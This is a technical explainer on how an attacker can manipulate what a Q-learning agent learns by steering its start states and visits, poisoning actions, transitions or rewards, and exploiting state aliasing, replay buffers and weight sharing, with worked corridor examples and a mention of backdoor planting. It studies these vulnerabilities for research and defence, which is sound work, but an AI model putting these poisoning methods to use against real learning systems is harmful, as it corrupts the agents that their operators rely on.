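# Manipulating Q-values by steering which states a reinforcement learning agent visits

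## Q-learning and what an attacker can control

Q-learning is a type of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. The program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, updates its estimates after every step, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. It learns only from the situations it encounters, so anyone who can influence which situations it encounters may also influence what it learns. They could do this by tampering with a simulator, choosing where each practice run begins, or playing against the program in an unusual way.

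Some ways of steering which states an agent visits only waste its time and leave its final Q-values correct, while others can teach it behaviour the attacker has chosen. The difference depends on how Q-learning calculates those values, as a very small example shows.

### A corridor with five cells

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The cell it stands in is the *state*. In cells 2, 3 and 4 it has two *actions*, left and right. Arriving in cell 5 earns a *reward* of 10, arriving in cell 1 earns 2, and every other step earns nothing. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. It ends when the robot reaches either end of the corridor, and the next one starts in cell 3. More generally, the starting state is drawn at random from a start distribution, as in the formal set-up of *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement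 Learning* (2022). In this example, the distribution assigns probability 1 to cell 3.

*Transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the current state and action. On a dry floor, "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 1. On a wet floor, the wheels might slip, so that the robot reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9 and stays in cell 3 with probability 0.1. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process (MDP), provided that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

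The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and a dry floor, the correct Q-value for "right" is 10 in cell 4 and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in cell 3. For "left" in cell 3 it is 7.29, because a robot that acts well afterwards would turn round in cell 2 and walk back to the big reward.

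The learner does not know these figures. It keeps a *Q-table* with one number for each *state-action pair*, six numbers in this corridor, and after every step it corrects one of them:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,·))

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′,·) is the highest number in the table for any action in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old number moves towards the new evidence.

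Suppose the table holds 2 for "right" in cell 3, 6 for "right" in cell 4 and 1 for "left" in cell 4. The robot steps right from cell 3, receives a reward of 0 and lands in cell 4. With α = 0.5, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the entry for "right" in cell 3 becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 3.7. The other five entries do not change.

The learner thus corrects its estimate for a state-action pair only when it visits that pair. Each correction uses another estimate, so an error in cell 4 will spread back to cell 3. The max term uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the robot takes it. This lets Q-learning estimate the value of good behaviour while the robot behaves differently, for instance by choosing half its actions at random.

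### Exploration and the share of visits

The learner has to act somewhat at random, because if it always takes the action that looks best, it may never find out how good the others are. The usual method is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The learner's *behaviour policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, including the random ones, while it gathers experience.

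In the corridor, suppose the table starts at zero and the robot's first few episodes end in cell 1. It learns that "left" brings a reward of 2, this value spreads to the neighbouring cells, and soon "left" looks best everywhere. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot then goes right only one time in twenty. Walking straight from cell 3 to cell 5 takes two moves right, which has a chance of 1 in 400. Starting in cell 2 lowers the chance of walking straight to cell 5 to 1 in 8,000, and starting in cell 4 raises it to 1 in 20. An attacker who controls only the starting cell, and not the rewards or transitions, can therefore change the chance of walking straight to the big reward by a factor of 400.

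This imbalance appears in the *visitation distribution*, which is the share of training steps that the learner spends in each state or state-action pair. A robot stuck in the leftward habit spends nearly all its steps on "left" in cell 3 and "left" in cell 2, so its *coverage*, the extent to which training has visited every state-action pair that matters, is poor. Coverage can still improve, and a theorem guarantees that the table converges on the correct values if the learner visits every pair infinitely often, the transition probabilities stay fixed and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

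Researchers also call the visitation distribution "occupancy", and they use it to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, compares several measures of this effort. If a measure treats all state-action pairs alike, falsifying a reward counts as the same effort in a frequently visited state as in a rarely visited one. If it weights pairs by occupancy, the frequently visited state counts as far more effort, because the attacker has to falsify the reward on every visit.

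### From a table to a neural network

Six numbers fit in a table, but backgammon has about 10^20 states, according to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022), and driving usually has infinitely many. Deep Q-learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights, which all states share, instead of overwriting a table entry.

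The learner also stops discarding its experience after each step. It keeps past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, in a *replay buffer*, and draws random batches from this store. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training minimises as the average, over draws from the buffer, of

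(y − Q(s,a;θ))²

where θ stands for the weights and y for the target, which in Q-learning is the same r + γ max Q(s′,·) as before. The average matters to an attacker. A transition that fills a tenth of the buffer carries a tenth of the weight, so the visitation distribution now sits inside the very thing the learner optimises. In a table, a thousand extra visits to cell 2 do no direct damage to the entry for cell 4. In a network they can, since the weights that fit cell 2 better may fit cell 4 worse.

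### Where an attacker can step in

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four exchanges. The environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation of it, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can interfere with any of these exchanges, and can also exploit the choice of where an episode begins and the behavior of other players.

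The start state is the earliest point of control and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Whoever runs the simulator or places the robot chooses it, and the corridor arithmetic shows how that choice can affect exploration.

An attacker who tampers with a sensor can make the agent's observation differ from the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a false observation affects the rest of the run only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. This is true for an agent that has finished learning. During training, a false observation also makes the learner attribute the reward and next state to the wrong cell of its Q-table. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) uses this effect in an attack that scrambles the learner's observations throughout training, so that the learner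 experiences different transition probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to change the environment or know its true transition probabilities.

The attacker may also swap the action before it reaches the environment. The robot chooses "right", but the motors receive "left", and the reward and next state follow from "left". In the protocol that MPI-SWS set out, the learner cannot detect the swap and attributes the result to the action it chose, so its data now shows "right" leading from cell 3 to cell 2. When this happens during training, it is called *action poisoning*.

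*Transition poisoning* achieves a similar result by changing the next state. An attacker may pick up the robot and put it elsewhere, change a simulator setting that governs friction, or replace the simulator's dynamics entirely. In McMahan and colleagues' scheme, changing the state has the widest effect of the four manipulations, because the observation, the reward and the following state all depend on it.

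An attacker who controls the reward hardly needs to steer at all. For fixed transition probabilities and a discount factor below 1, every possible table of Q-values is the correct table for exactly one table of rewards, as MPI-SWS explain, and the rewards follow from

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max Q(s′,·)]

where E averages over the possible next states. To make "left" in cell 3 worth 5 while the best action in cell 2 is worth 3, the attacker pays 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3 for that step, and works out the remaining entries in the same way. Such *reward poisoning* can teach any target policy (the behaviour the attacker wants the learner to end up with) as long as the false rewards may be arbitrarily large and may depend on the action. Caps on the reward, say between 0 and 1, put some policies out of reach. Steering offers no such freedom, and it is the more interesting problem for that reason.

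The last method needs no access to the learner's system. In a two-player game, the next state and the learner's reward depend on both players' moves, and *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who controls one player while the other is learning. Its model explicitly allows for states that the players never visit under a given pair of policies. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on trained agents, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) call the corresponding attack after training "natural adversarial examples". The adversary uses only moves that the environment permits to create situations that the agent handles badly.

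Real attackers face limits at each of these points. McMahan and colleagues represent these limits as a set of feasible manipulations, which can depend on what has happened so far in the step. For example, a forged camera image may have to look much like the real one to go unnoticed.

### Steering visits and steering outcomes

An attacker who just moves the start state changes only how often each state-action pair occurs. The learner sees more of one part of the corridor and less of another, but every recorded reward and transition is still accurate. An attacker who swaps actions or moves the robot also changes what follows an action, so the learner gathers evidence about an environment that differs from the real one.

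When outcomes are random, the outcomes within each state-action pair must keep their original probabilities for steering to count as a change of visits alone. On the wet floor, the robot's wheels spin one time in ten. If an attacker adds water until they spin half the time, every transition in the learner's records could still have occurred on the original floor. But the proportions are wrong, and the correct value of "right" in cell 4 falls from about 9.89 to about 9.09.

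The type of attack also depends on which action the learner records. Suppose someone pushes a robot left when it had selected "right". The push is action poisoning if the learner records "right". If it records "left", the entry is accurate and the push has changed only the visitation distribution.

Other players make the distinction less clear. Their moves falsify nothing, but they help determine what follows the learner's own move. Standen and colleagues note this difficulty in independent Q-learning, where several agents each run their own Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment. As the others change their policies, the environment appears to each learner to change. The method often works anyway, but an opponent can cause such changes on purpose, and the values a learner acquires against one style of play may be wrong against another, even though every game in the buffer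 really took place.

Attackers may not need to forge data to do serious harm. *Fox in the Henhouse* introduces an attack on developers who train their agents alongside policies obtained from third parties. The attack poisons the training data solely through legitimate interactions with the environment, and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off later. With 3% of the data corrupted, its success rate peaked above 90% and it cut the victim's returns by 80%. However, even legitimate interactions can change the transition probabilities, because a third party acting in the same environment can influence what follows the learner's moves as well as which states come up.

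### Attacks on learning and attacks on a finished policy

A *training-time attack* changes what the agent learns, while a *test-time attack* exploits a policy that no longer changes. Demontis and colleagues list different aims for each. During training, the attacker may want the agent to adopt a target policy everywhere or only in a few selected states, or to learn nothing useful. After training, the attacker may try to bring about a chosen *target state*, such as a car against the guardrail, or to minimize the agent's reward.

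The two problems also differ in difficulty. A finished policy reacts to the attacker according to a fixed rule, and McMahan and colleagues show that choosing the best attack on it is itself an MDP, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. A learner's reactions change as its Q-values change, partly because of the attack.

*UNIDOOR* (2025), a study of backdoors, adopts an existing distinction between inner-loop and outer-loop attacks on training. In an inner-loop attack, the adversary sits between the agent and the environment and manipulates each step as it happens. In an outer-loop attack, the adversary alters a whole batch of stored transitions at once. Editing a replay buffer is an outer-loop attack and changes experience the agent has already collected, whereas steering determines what experience the agent collects.

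### Where the research comes from

The subject has no single founding paper. One line of work starts from data poisoning in supervised learning, where an attacker relabels training examples and the learner copies the false labels. Researchers at MPI-SWS point out that this attack works on an agent that imitates recorded actions but fails on most reinforcement learners, which judge actions by the rewards that follow them. Ma and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning by falsifying the rewards in a fixed set of training data (*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, 2019). Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze then let the attacker change transitions as well (*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, 2020). The "teaching" in that title refers to machine teaching, the study of how to arrange a learner's experience so that it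 reaches a given result. Liu and Lai's work on action poisoning followed in 2021.

Research on trained agents began differently, with the discovery that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. McMahan and colleagues date the first such attacks on reinforcement learning agents to 2017. Much of the rest of this research is on adversarial policies, in which the attacker is another player, and robust MDPs, in which the designer plans for the worst transition probabilities within some range.

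Current classifications sort attacks by the component the attacker alters. Wu and colleagues, who review work from 2021 to 2025, divide them into attacks on the state, the action, the reward and the model (the network's parameters). They find that most target the state, a category that includes both transition poisoning and forged observations. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) instead groups training-time attacks into reward, action and environment poisoning. Neither scheme has a separate category for an attacker who changes only how often the agent visits each state, so the evidence on that question is scattered among results obtained for other purposes.

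## When visit frequencies change learned values, and when they cannot

In theory, an attacker who controls only how often the learner tries each action in each state, and leaves rewards and transition probabilities unchanged, has almost no influence over the values that Q-learning eventually learns. The classic proof that Q-learning converges allows any visit frequencies, as long as the learner never stops trying any action in any state. Real training runs rarely meet all of the proof's conditions, though, and the attacker can exploit any that fail.

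### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries of the Q-table converge to the correct values with probability 1 when all of the following hold:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and its transition probabilities and average rewards stay fixed.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The discount factor is below 1. (A variant of the proof allows γ = 1 if every run is bound to end eventually.)
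- The table holds a separate entry for every state-action pair.
- The learner tries every pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates on successive visits add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The rule α = 1/k on the k-th visit to a pair meets the last condition, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. The infinite sum lets the learner move far enough to correct any bad initial value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of each random outcome shrink toward zero. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits may seem demanding, but they argue that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy with finitely many.

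These conditions do not require the learner to divide its time in any particular way. Suppose it visits one pair only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The pair's share of all steps shrinks towards zero, but the number of visits is infinite, so its entry still converges. Nor does each step have to start where the last one ended. An attacker could pick up the robot after every move and put it down in another cell, and the table would still converge to the correct values, provided that the learner records the cell it actually reached and treats the new cell as a fresh start.

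The reason is visible in the equation that the correct values satisfy:

Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,·)

R(s,a) is the average reward, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Visit frequencies do not appear in the equation, so they affect only how quickly the entries become accurate.

Watkins and Dayan's proof represents Q-learning as a card game. Each card records one step of the learner's experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial Q-table at the bottom. To play action a in state s, the player goes down from the top to the first card for that pair, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the learning rate on that visit. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card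 and looks further down for another card for the same pair. A player who reaches the bottom collects the initial value and stops. The entries in the Q-table are exactly the values of playing this game optimally, and as the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment. A million extra cards for "left" in cell 2 make no difference to a player looking for "right" in cell 4, who skips them.

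The max term also makes Q-learning *off-policy*, meaning that its updates do not depend on which action the learner takes next. On-policy methods update on the actions the learner takes, and as Singh et al. note, a convergence proof for them has to specify the exploration in more detail. An attacker who makes an on-policy learner behave oddly may change the values the learner is trying to estimate, whereas in tabular Q-learning those values stay the same.

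### Training that stops too early

Nobody trains forever, so the practical question is how much damage neglect can do in a limited number of steps. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for a learner that follows a fixed behaviour policy along a single path, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let μ_min be the long-run share of steps that go to the least-visited pair, and let d be the largest error we will accept in any entry. With high probability, the learner reaches that accuracy after roughly

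1 / (μ_min (1−γ)⁴ d²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1−γ))

steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The mixing time, t_mix, is the number of steps after which the robot's position hardly depends on where it started. The second term is therefore a warm-up cost, and demanding more accuracy barely increases it.

Both terms have μ_min in the denominator, so an attacker who makes the rarest pair ten times rarer makes the guaranteed training time ten times longer. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the first term is a million divided by μ_min. That is six million steps if the corridor's six pairs are visited equally often, and ten billion if one of them is visited only once in 10,000 steps. The corridor needs far fewer steps than this, because the formula covers the worst environment of a given size. But a matching lower bound for Q-learning confirms that some environments do require about as many steps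 as the formula gives, so the dependence on μ_min is real.

*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) cites an earlier, looser bound by Qu and Wierman that contained μ_min squared, so a tenfold reduction in visits would increase the time a hundredfold. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) analyses the same two quantities and says μ_min captures the "information bottleneck" caused by the least-visited pair.

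The learning rate affects how much neglect hurts. Chen and colleagues' bound uses a rate tuned to the length of the run and to μ_min. In 1997 Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, examined the simpler rule of about 1/k on the k-th visit, for a learner whose pairs come up independently with fixed probabilities. For γ above 1/2, and as long as the exponent is below 1/2, the error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as

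1 / t^(R(1−γ))

where R is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the commonest. If γ = 0.9 and all pairs are equally common, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many steps. If the rarest pair comes up half as often as the commonest, the exponent falls to 0.05 and halving the bound takes about a million times as many. This is an upper limit on the error, and Szepesvari says that it is not tight. It does suggest that a learner with a badly chosen learning rate gives the attacker far more leverage than the newer bound implies.

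Neglect can change a decision, as a small example shows. In state s0, "left" gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, and the learner already knows this. "Right" gives no reward and leads to state c, where the only action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of "right" is 0.9, so the learner should go right. Its value estimates for "right" and for c start at zero, and its learning rate is α = 0.5.

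| Trips to the right | Value of c | Value of "right" in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 |

On the first trip, the learner updates "right" before it has found any reward at c. Each later trip passes back only part of an estimate that is still too low. "Right" overtakes "left" on the fourth trip.

Until then the learner goes right only when it explores, say with probability 0.05 per episode. If the attacker lets 20 episodes start in s0 and starts the rest elsewhere, there is about a 98% chance that the learner goes right fewer than four times and ends up preferring the worse action. With 100 starts in s0 the attacker succeeds about 26% of the time, and with 200 about 1%. The learner's data is accurate in every case, but when the attack succeeds, it includes too few samples of going right from s0.

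The attacker also has to keep the learner away from c. If many other episodes start in c, the learner soon learns that c is worth 1, and the first trip to the right raises "right" to 0.45 and the second to 0.675. Two trips are now enough, and the attacker's chance of success with 20 starts in s0 falls from 98% to about 74%. Visits to a state downstream of the target state can therefore spoil the attack, even if the attacker doesn't care about that downstream state.

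Too few visits to a state can also make an action that leads there look too good. The max term picks the highest estimate in the next state, and when the estimates are noisy, the highest is often too high by chance. For example, suppose a state has two actions, each of which pays +1 or −1 with equal probability and then ends the episode. The correct value of both is 0. After one try of each with α = 0.5, starting from zero, each entry is either 0.5 or −0.5, and the higher of the two averages 0.25. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to this state with no immediate reward will look worth about 0.225 on average. More visits and a shrinking learning rate would remove this error. Chen and colleagues find the same asymmetry in a version of Q-learning that updates every entry at once. The leading term in their bound on overestimates is 1/√(1−γ) times the one for underestimates, or about 3.2 times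 for γ = 0.9.

These errors are temporary if the learner keeps exploring after the attacker leaves. A learner that gradually stops trying the actions it estimates to be worse may keep the errors permanently. Szepesvari points out that such a learner's long-run visits exclude the actions it has stopped trying, so the assumptions behind his bound no longer hold. Dropping those actions does little harm if they really are worse, but here the attacker has influenced which actions look worse.

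### States that share an entry

If each state has its own table entries and the agent trains for long enough, an attacker can't change the values it eventually learns by steering which states it visits. Steering can change these values when several states share an entry, which is called *state aliasing*. This happens when a robot's sensors can't distinguish two places, or when a designer groups similar states to keep the table small.

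In 1995 Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, worked out what Q-learning converges to in this case. They assume that the behaviour policy is fixed, that it gives every action a positive probability in every state, and that the visitation distribution settles down to the same long-run shares from any start. If X is a group of states that share entries, the learned values satisfy

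Q(X,a) = Σ w(s|X) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(Y|s,a) max Q(Y,·) ]

The first sum runs over the states s in group X, and the second over the possible next groups Y. The weight w(s|X) is the fraction of visits to group X that are visits to s. In the "soft" version that the paper's title refers to, a state can belong to several groups with fixed probabilities, which also enter the weight. The paper notes that the learned values depend on the behaviour policy, unlike those in an ordinary table.

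So the learner still converges, but now the attacker can influence the answer. The simplest case has two states, x and y, which share one entry for each action. Action a pays +1 in x and −1 in y, action b pays 0 in both, and every episode ends after one action. If p is the share of visits to x, then

Q(a) = p × 1 + (1−p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

With p = 0.7, the learned value of a is 0.4, so the learner chooses a. If the attacker starts more episodes in y and lowers p to 0.4, the value becomes −0.2 and the learner switches to b. More training at p = 0.4 won't correct this, because −0.2 is the accurate average of what the learner saw. If the robot meets x 70% of the time again after training, choosing a would earn 0.4 per episode on average, but the learner chooses b and earns nothing.

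Strictly, p is the fraction of the learner's trials of a that take place in x. This equals x's share of visits if the learner picks its own actions and cannot tell x from y. But sometimes a person who can tell them apart controls the robot while it gathers data. Suppose this person always tries a in y but only one time in ten in x. Even if 70% of all visits are to x, only about 19% of the trials of a take place there, and the learned value of a drops to −0.62. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) uses weights like these, which can differ between actions. Its learner estimates transition probabilities and plans with them instead of using Q-learning, but it also averages over merged states according to how often it sampled each one.

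Starre and colleagues also show that samples from merged states can depend on one another. Where the robot goes after one visit may affect which of the hidden states it returns to, and so the odds of each outcome on the next visit. One well-timed intervention by an attacker could therefore influence several later samples. The researchers use a statistical method that allows for this dependence to show that the learner's estimates still approach the visit-weighted average. They recover a performance guarantee when the merged states behave similarly, but the average still depends on how often each state is visited.

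#### How much the attacker can gain from aliasing

The difference between the merged states limits how much the attacker can gain. In the example, Q(a) changes by the change in p times the gap between the two rewards, which is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the reward for a were 0.50 in x and 0.49 in y, the same shift in p would change Q(a) by 0.003, which would rarely affect a decision.

*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) extends this reasoning to continuous positions. If each corridor cell is a metre of floor and the learner records only which cell the robot is in, the learned value for a cell averages over the positions inside it, weighted by how often exploration takes the robot to each one. An attacker who always starts the robot near the right-hand edge of cell 3 makes "right" seem more likely to lead to cell 4, although the floor hasn't changed. Because the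 learner records only the cell, it may be unable to distinguish this change in visits from a change in transition probabilities.

They also bound the damage. In their model the learner minimises costs, and each position belongs to a bin no wider than L. Suppose that moving a distance of 1 changes the immediate cost by at most K_c, and moves the distribution of next positions by at most K_T (measured as the average distance it has to shift). If the state space is bounded and γK_T is below 1, the total cost under the learned policy exceeds the best possible by at most

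2 K_c L / ((1−γ)² (1−γK_T))

The bound doesn't depend on how visits are distributed within each bin, so once learning has converged, steering the robot around inside the bins can't do more damage than the bound allows. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and both constants equal to 1, it is 2,000L, so the bins must be a thousandth of a unit wide to bring it down to 2.

Distance in a network can have a similar effect. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, study many agents that each look only at their neighbourhood and so merge states that differ only outside it. When agents influence only their direct neighbours, the states an agent merges differ in value by at most γ^κ/(1−γ), where κ is the radius of its view and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9 this is about 1.2 at a radius of 20 and 0.05 at a radius of 50. An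 attacker who steers only distant parts of the network should therefore have little effect on an agent with a wide view. They also give what they believe is the first finite-time bound for this kind of Q-learning with merged states.

A learner can use memory to distinguish states that look alike. For example, a robot that has just turned a corner found only near x can rule out being in y. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021), the learner treats a short record of its recent observations and actions as the state. The learned values converge to those of an approximate model, and under certain conditions the resulting error shrinks exponentially as the record gets longer. Roughly, these conditions require that the learner's beliefs about the hidden state stop depending on its initial beliefs.

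But adding memory makes the table bigger. With five observations and two actions, the table needs 10 entries without memory, and 100 if the learner also remembers the previous observation and action. Each entry needs its own visits, so μ_min falls and the learner needs more training. A designer who separates merged states to protect the learner from a biased average also makes it easier for an attacker to keep some entries from getting enough visits. I expect most practical systems to have some exposure to both problems.

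### Shared weights and replayed experience

A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so any state can be partly aliased with others. When the network cannot fit every state-action pair, it fits pairs that are common in the replay buffer better than rare ones.

Take a "network" with a single weight θ that outputs θ for one pair and 2θ for another, where the correct value of both is 1. No choice of θ gets both right. If m is the share of the buffer that belongs to the first pair, the error is smallest at

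θ = (2 − m) / (4 − 3m)

The network's estimate for the first pair is about 0.85 when m = 0.9 and 0.6 when m = 0.5. If another action in the same state is worth 0.7, and the network estimates that value correctly, then reducing m from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the learner switch to that action. The two states in the aliasing example are the extreme case, because the network must give both the same output, and the least-squares value is again 2p − 1.

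A network large enough to fit every state-action pair exactly can reach zero error however the pairs are weighted. Visit frequencies then mainly affect how fast each value improves and the values the network predicts for states not visited in training. The danger from steering therefore depends on the size of the network and the length of training as well as on the attacker.

Replay changes how much a lack of visits distorts the learned values, and sometimes it reduces the distortion. In the example with s0 and c, a tabular learner that discards each transition after one use needs four trips to the right. If it stores its transitions and replays them many times, one trip is enough, because replay raises the value of c to 1 and then the value of "right" to 0.9. An attacker who allows 20 starts now succeeds only if the learner never goes right, so the probability of success falls from 98% to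 about 36%.

The drawback of reusing old experience is that the learner relies more heavily on a small sample. Watkins and Dayan observed that this biases Q-learning towards the particular rewards and transitions it has seen, and that endless reuse amounts to finding the best actions for that sample. Suppose c gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, instead of always giving 1. The average is the same, but after four trips there is a 66% chance that the learner has never seen the reward. In that case, replaying those four trips a million times will only reinforce an estimate of zero for c.

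#### Why the values can diverge

Shared weights can also make Q-learning diverge, so that its values grow without limit. In a table with known transition probabilities, updating every entry at once shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, and the convergence proofs rely on this. With shared weights, correcting one value may push another further from its true value. Singh and colleagues show that averaging within fixed groups does not cause divergence, but other ways of sharing weights can.

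In this example, every reward is 0, so every correct Q-value is also 0. The only action in state d leads to state e. In e, the agent can press a button or wait, and either action ends the episode. The agent estimates the value of moving from d to e as θ, the value of pressing the button as 2θ, and the value of waiting as always 0, where θ is a single learned weight. θ starts at 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

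When the learner moves from d to e, its target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. This is above its estimate of θ, so the update raises θ by 0.8αθ. When it presses the button, it discovers that the reward is 0 and lowers θ by 4αθ. (The error is 2θ, and the factor of 2 in the output doubles its effect on the weight.) If it presses the button in a fraction q of its episodes, the average change per episode is about

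αθ (0.8 − 4q)

for small α. Below q = 0.2 the weight grows without limit, even though every reward the learner has ever received was 0.

An epsilon-greedy learner is safe at first because pressing the button looks best, so it presses the button about 95% of the time. But suppose an attacker cuts off nine runs in ten just as the robot enters e, and the learner treats the interruption as a time limit, so it still includes the estimated value of e in its update target. Then q falls below 0.1 and θ grows. The same visits would be harmless in a table with separate entries, because the value of moving to e could never rise above 0.9 times the stored value of e. Off-policy learning with shared weights carries this risk because the target relies on an action that rarely appears in the training data.

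It is an open question whether an attacker could do this to a modern deep Q-network. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel note that results for neural networks typically lack convergence proofs, and none of the work described above trains a deep Q-network against an attacker who changes only visit frequencies. *Fox in the Henhouse* comes closer, but its attacker can also change what follows the victim's actions. The evidence that steering alone could manipulate deep Q-learning therefore comes from theory and small examples, which establish that the effect is possible but not how large it would be.

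### The order of visits

With a constant learning rate α, the order of visits affects a Q-value as well as their number. The latest visit to a state-action pair has weight α in that pair's Q-value, the one before it α(1−α), the one before that α(1−α)², and so on. These weights are the coin-toss probabilities in Watkins and Dayan's card game. If the learning rate is instead 1/k on the kth visit to the pair, every visit has the same weight.

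In the earlier example, states x and y share an entry. If Q(a) has reached 0.4 and α is a constant 0.1, four consecutive trials of a in y lower it to −1 + 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about −0.08, and the learner switches to b. The attacker can cause this switch without changing the overall share of visits much, as long as those four trials come last. With α = 1/k, the same four trials after a thousand earlier ones would lower the value by less than 0.01.

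A constant learning rate α also breaks the theorem's last condition, because the squared rates no longer add up to a finite number. The Q-value of an action with random outcomes then keeps fluctuating however long training lasts. Chen and colleagues' bound allows a rate that stays constant during a run, but that rate has to be smaller for longer runs, so leaving α at 0.1 whatever the run's length doesn't give the same guarantee.

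An attacker who can watch the learner may exploit these fluctuations without any aliasing. Suppose an action pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2, and the alternative pays 0. With α = 0.5, a single loss always pushes the action's value below zero. The attacker waits for a loss and then keeps the robot away from that state until training ends. The outcomes still occur with their true probabilities, but the learned value is biased because the attacker chose when to stop sampling them.

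Equal weighting gives limited protection. With α = 1/k, the entry is a plain average, which turns negative as soon as losses outnumber wins. The probability that this ever happens, and so that a patient attacker succeeds, is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. The attack doesn't contradict the theorem because it ends the visits, which the theorem requires to continue forever. A learner can also cause the same error without an attacker, by giving up on a good action after an unlucky start.

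Timing also matters because many learners explore a great deal at first and less as training goes on. Suppose the exploration rate ε falls from 1 to 0.05 according to the total number of steps, and the attacker allows 100 episodes to start in s0. These episodes would produce about 50 trips to the right at the beginning of training, but only two or three on average at the end. The learner from the earlier example would then fail to make its four trips about 76% of the time.

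A replay buffer adds another way to use timing, because it has a limited size and usually discards the oldest transitions first. If it holds 10,000 transitions, then 10,000 steps elsewhere remove all the data from s0. A table would keep its old entry for s0 until the robot returned, but a network keeps adjusting the weights that s0 shares with other states, with no data from s0 left to correct any resulting change in s0's value.

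## Choosing what follows an action: altered transitions and altered actions

An attacker who changes what follows an action can make Q-learning converge to the wrong values, even in a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. Each entry converges to an average over the next states that the learner records, so an attacker can shift that average by changing how often each next state occurs. Watkins and Dayan's theorem still holds, but Q-learning now converges to the correct values for the attacker's altered environment.

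Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth +1 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth −1 with probability 0.1, while a safe action is worth 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the risky action's correct value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the learner should take it. If an attacker raises the probability of the bad outcome to q, the value becomes 1 − 2q, which is below 0.5 when q exceeds 0.25. At q = 0.3, which the attacker can reach by diverting only two in nine of the tries that would have succeeded, the learned value is 0.4 and the learner chooses the safe action.

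More training doesn't help the learner here. With a learning rate of 1/k and q = 0.3, it still has about an 11% chance of preferring the risky action after 100 tries, because it may have been lucky, but well below a 0.1% chance after 1,000 tries.

The error also spreads to states the attacker hasn't tampered with. Suppose an earlier state offers a choice between collecting 0.6 at once and moving on to the risky-or-safe decision. Moving on is really worth 0.8, but the learner now values it at 0.5, so it takes the 0.6.

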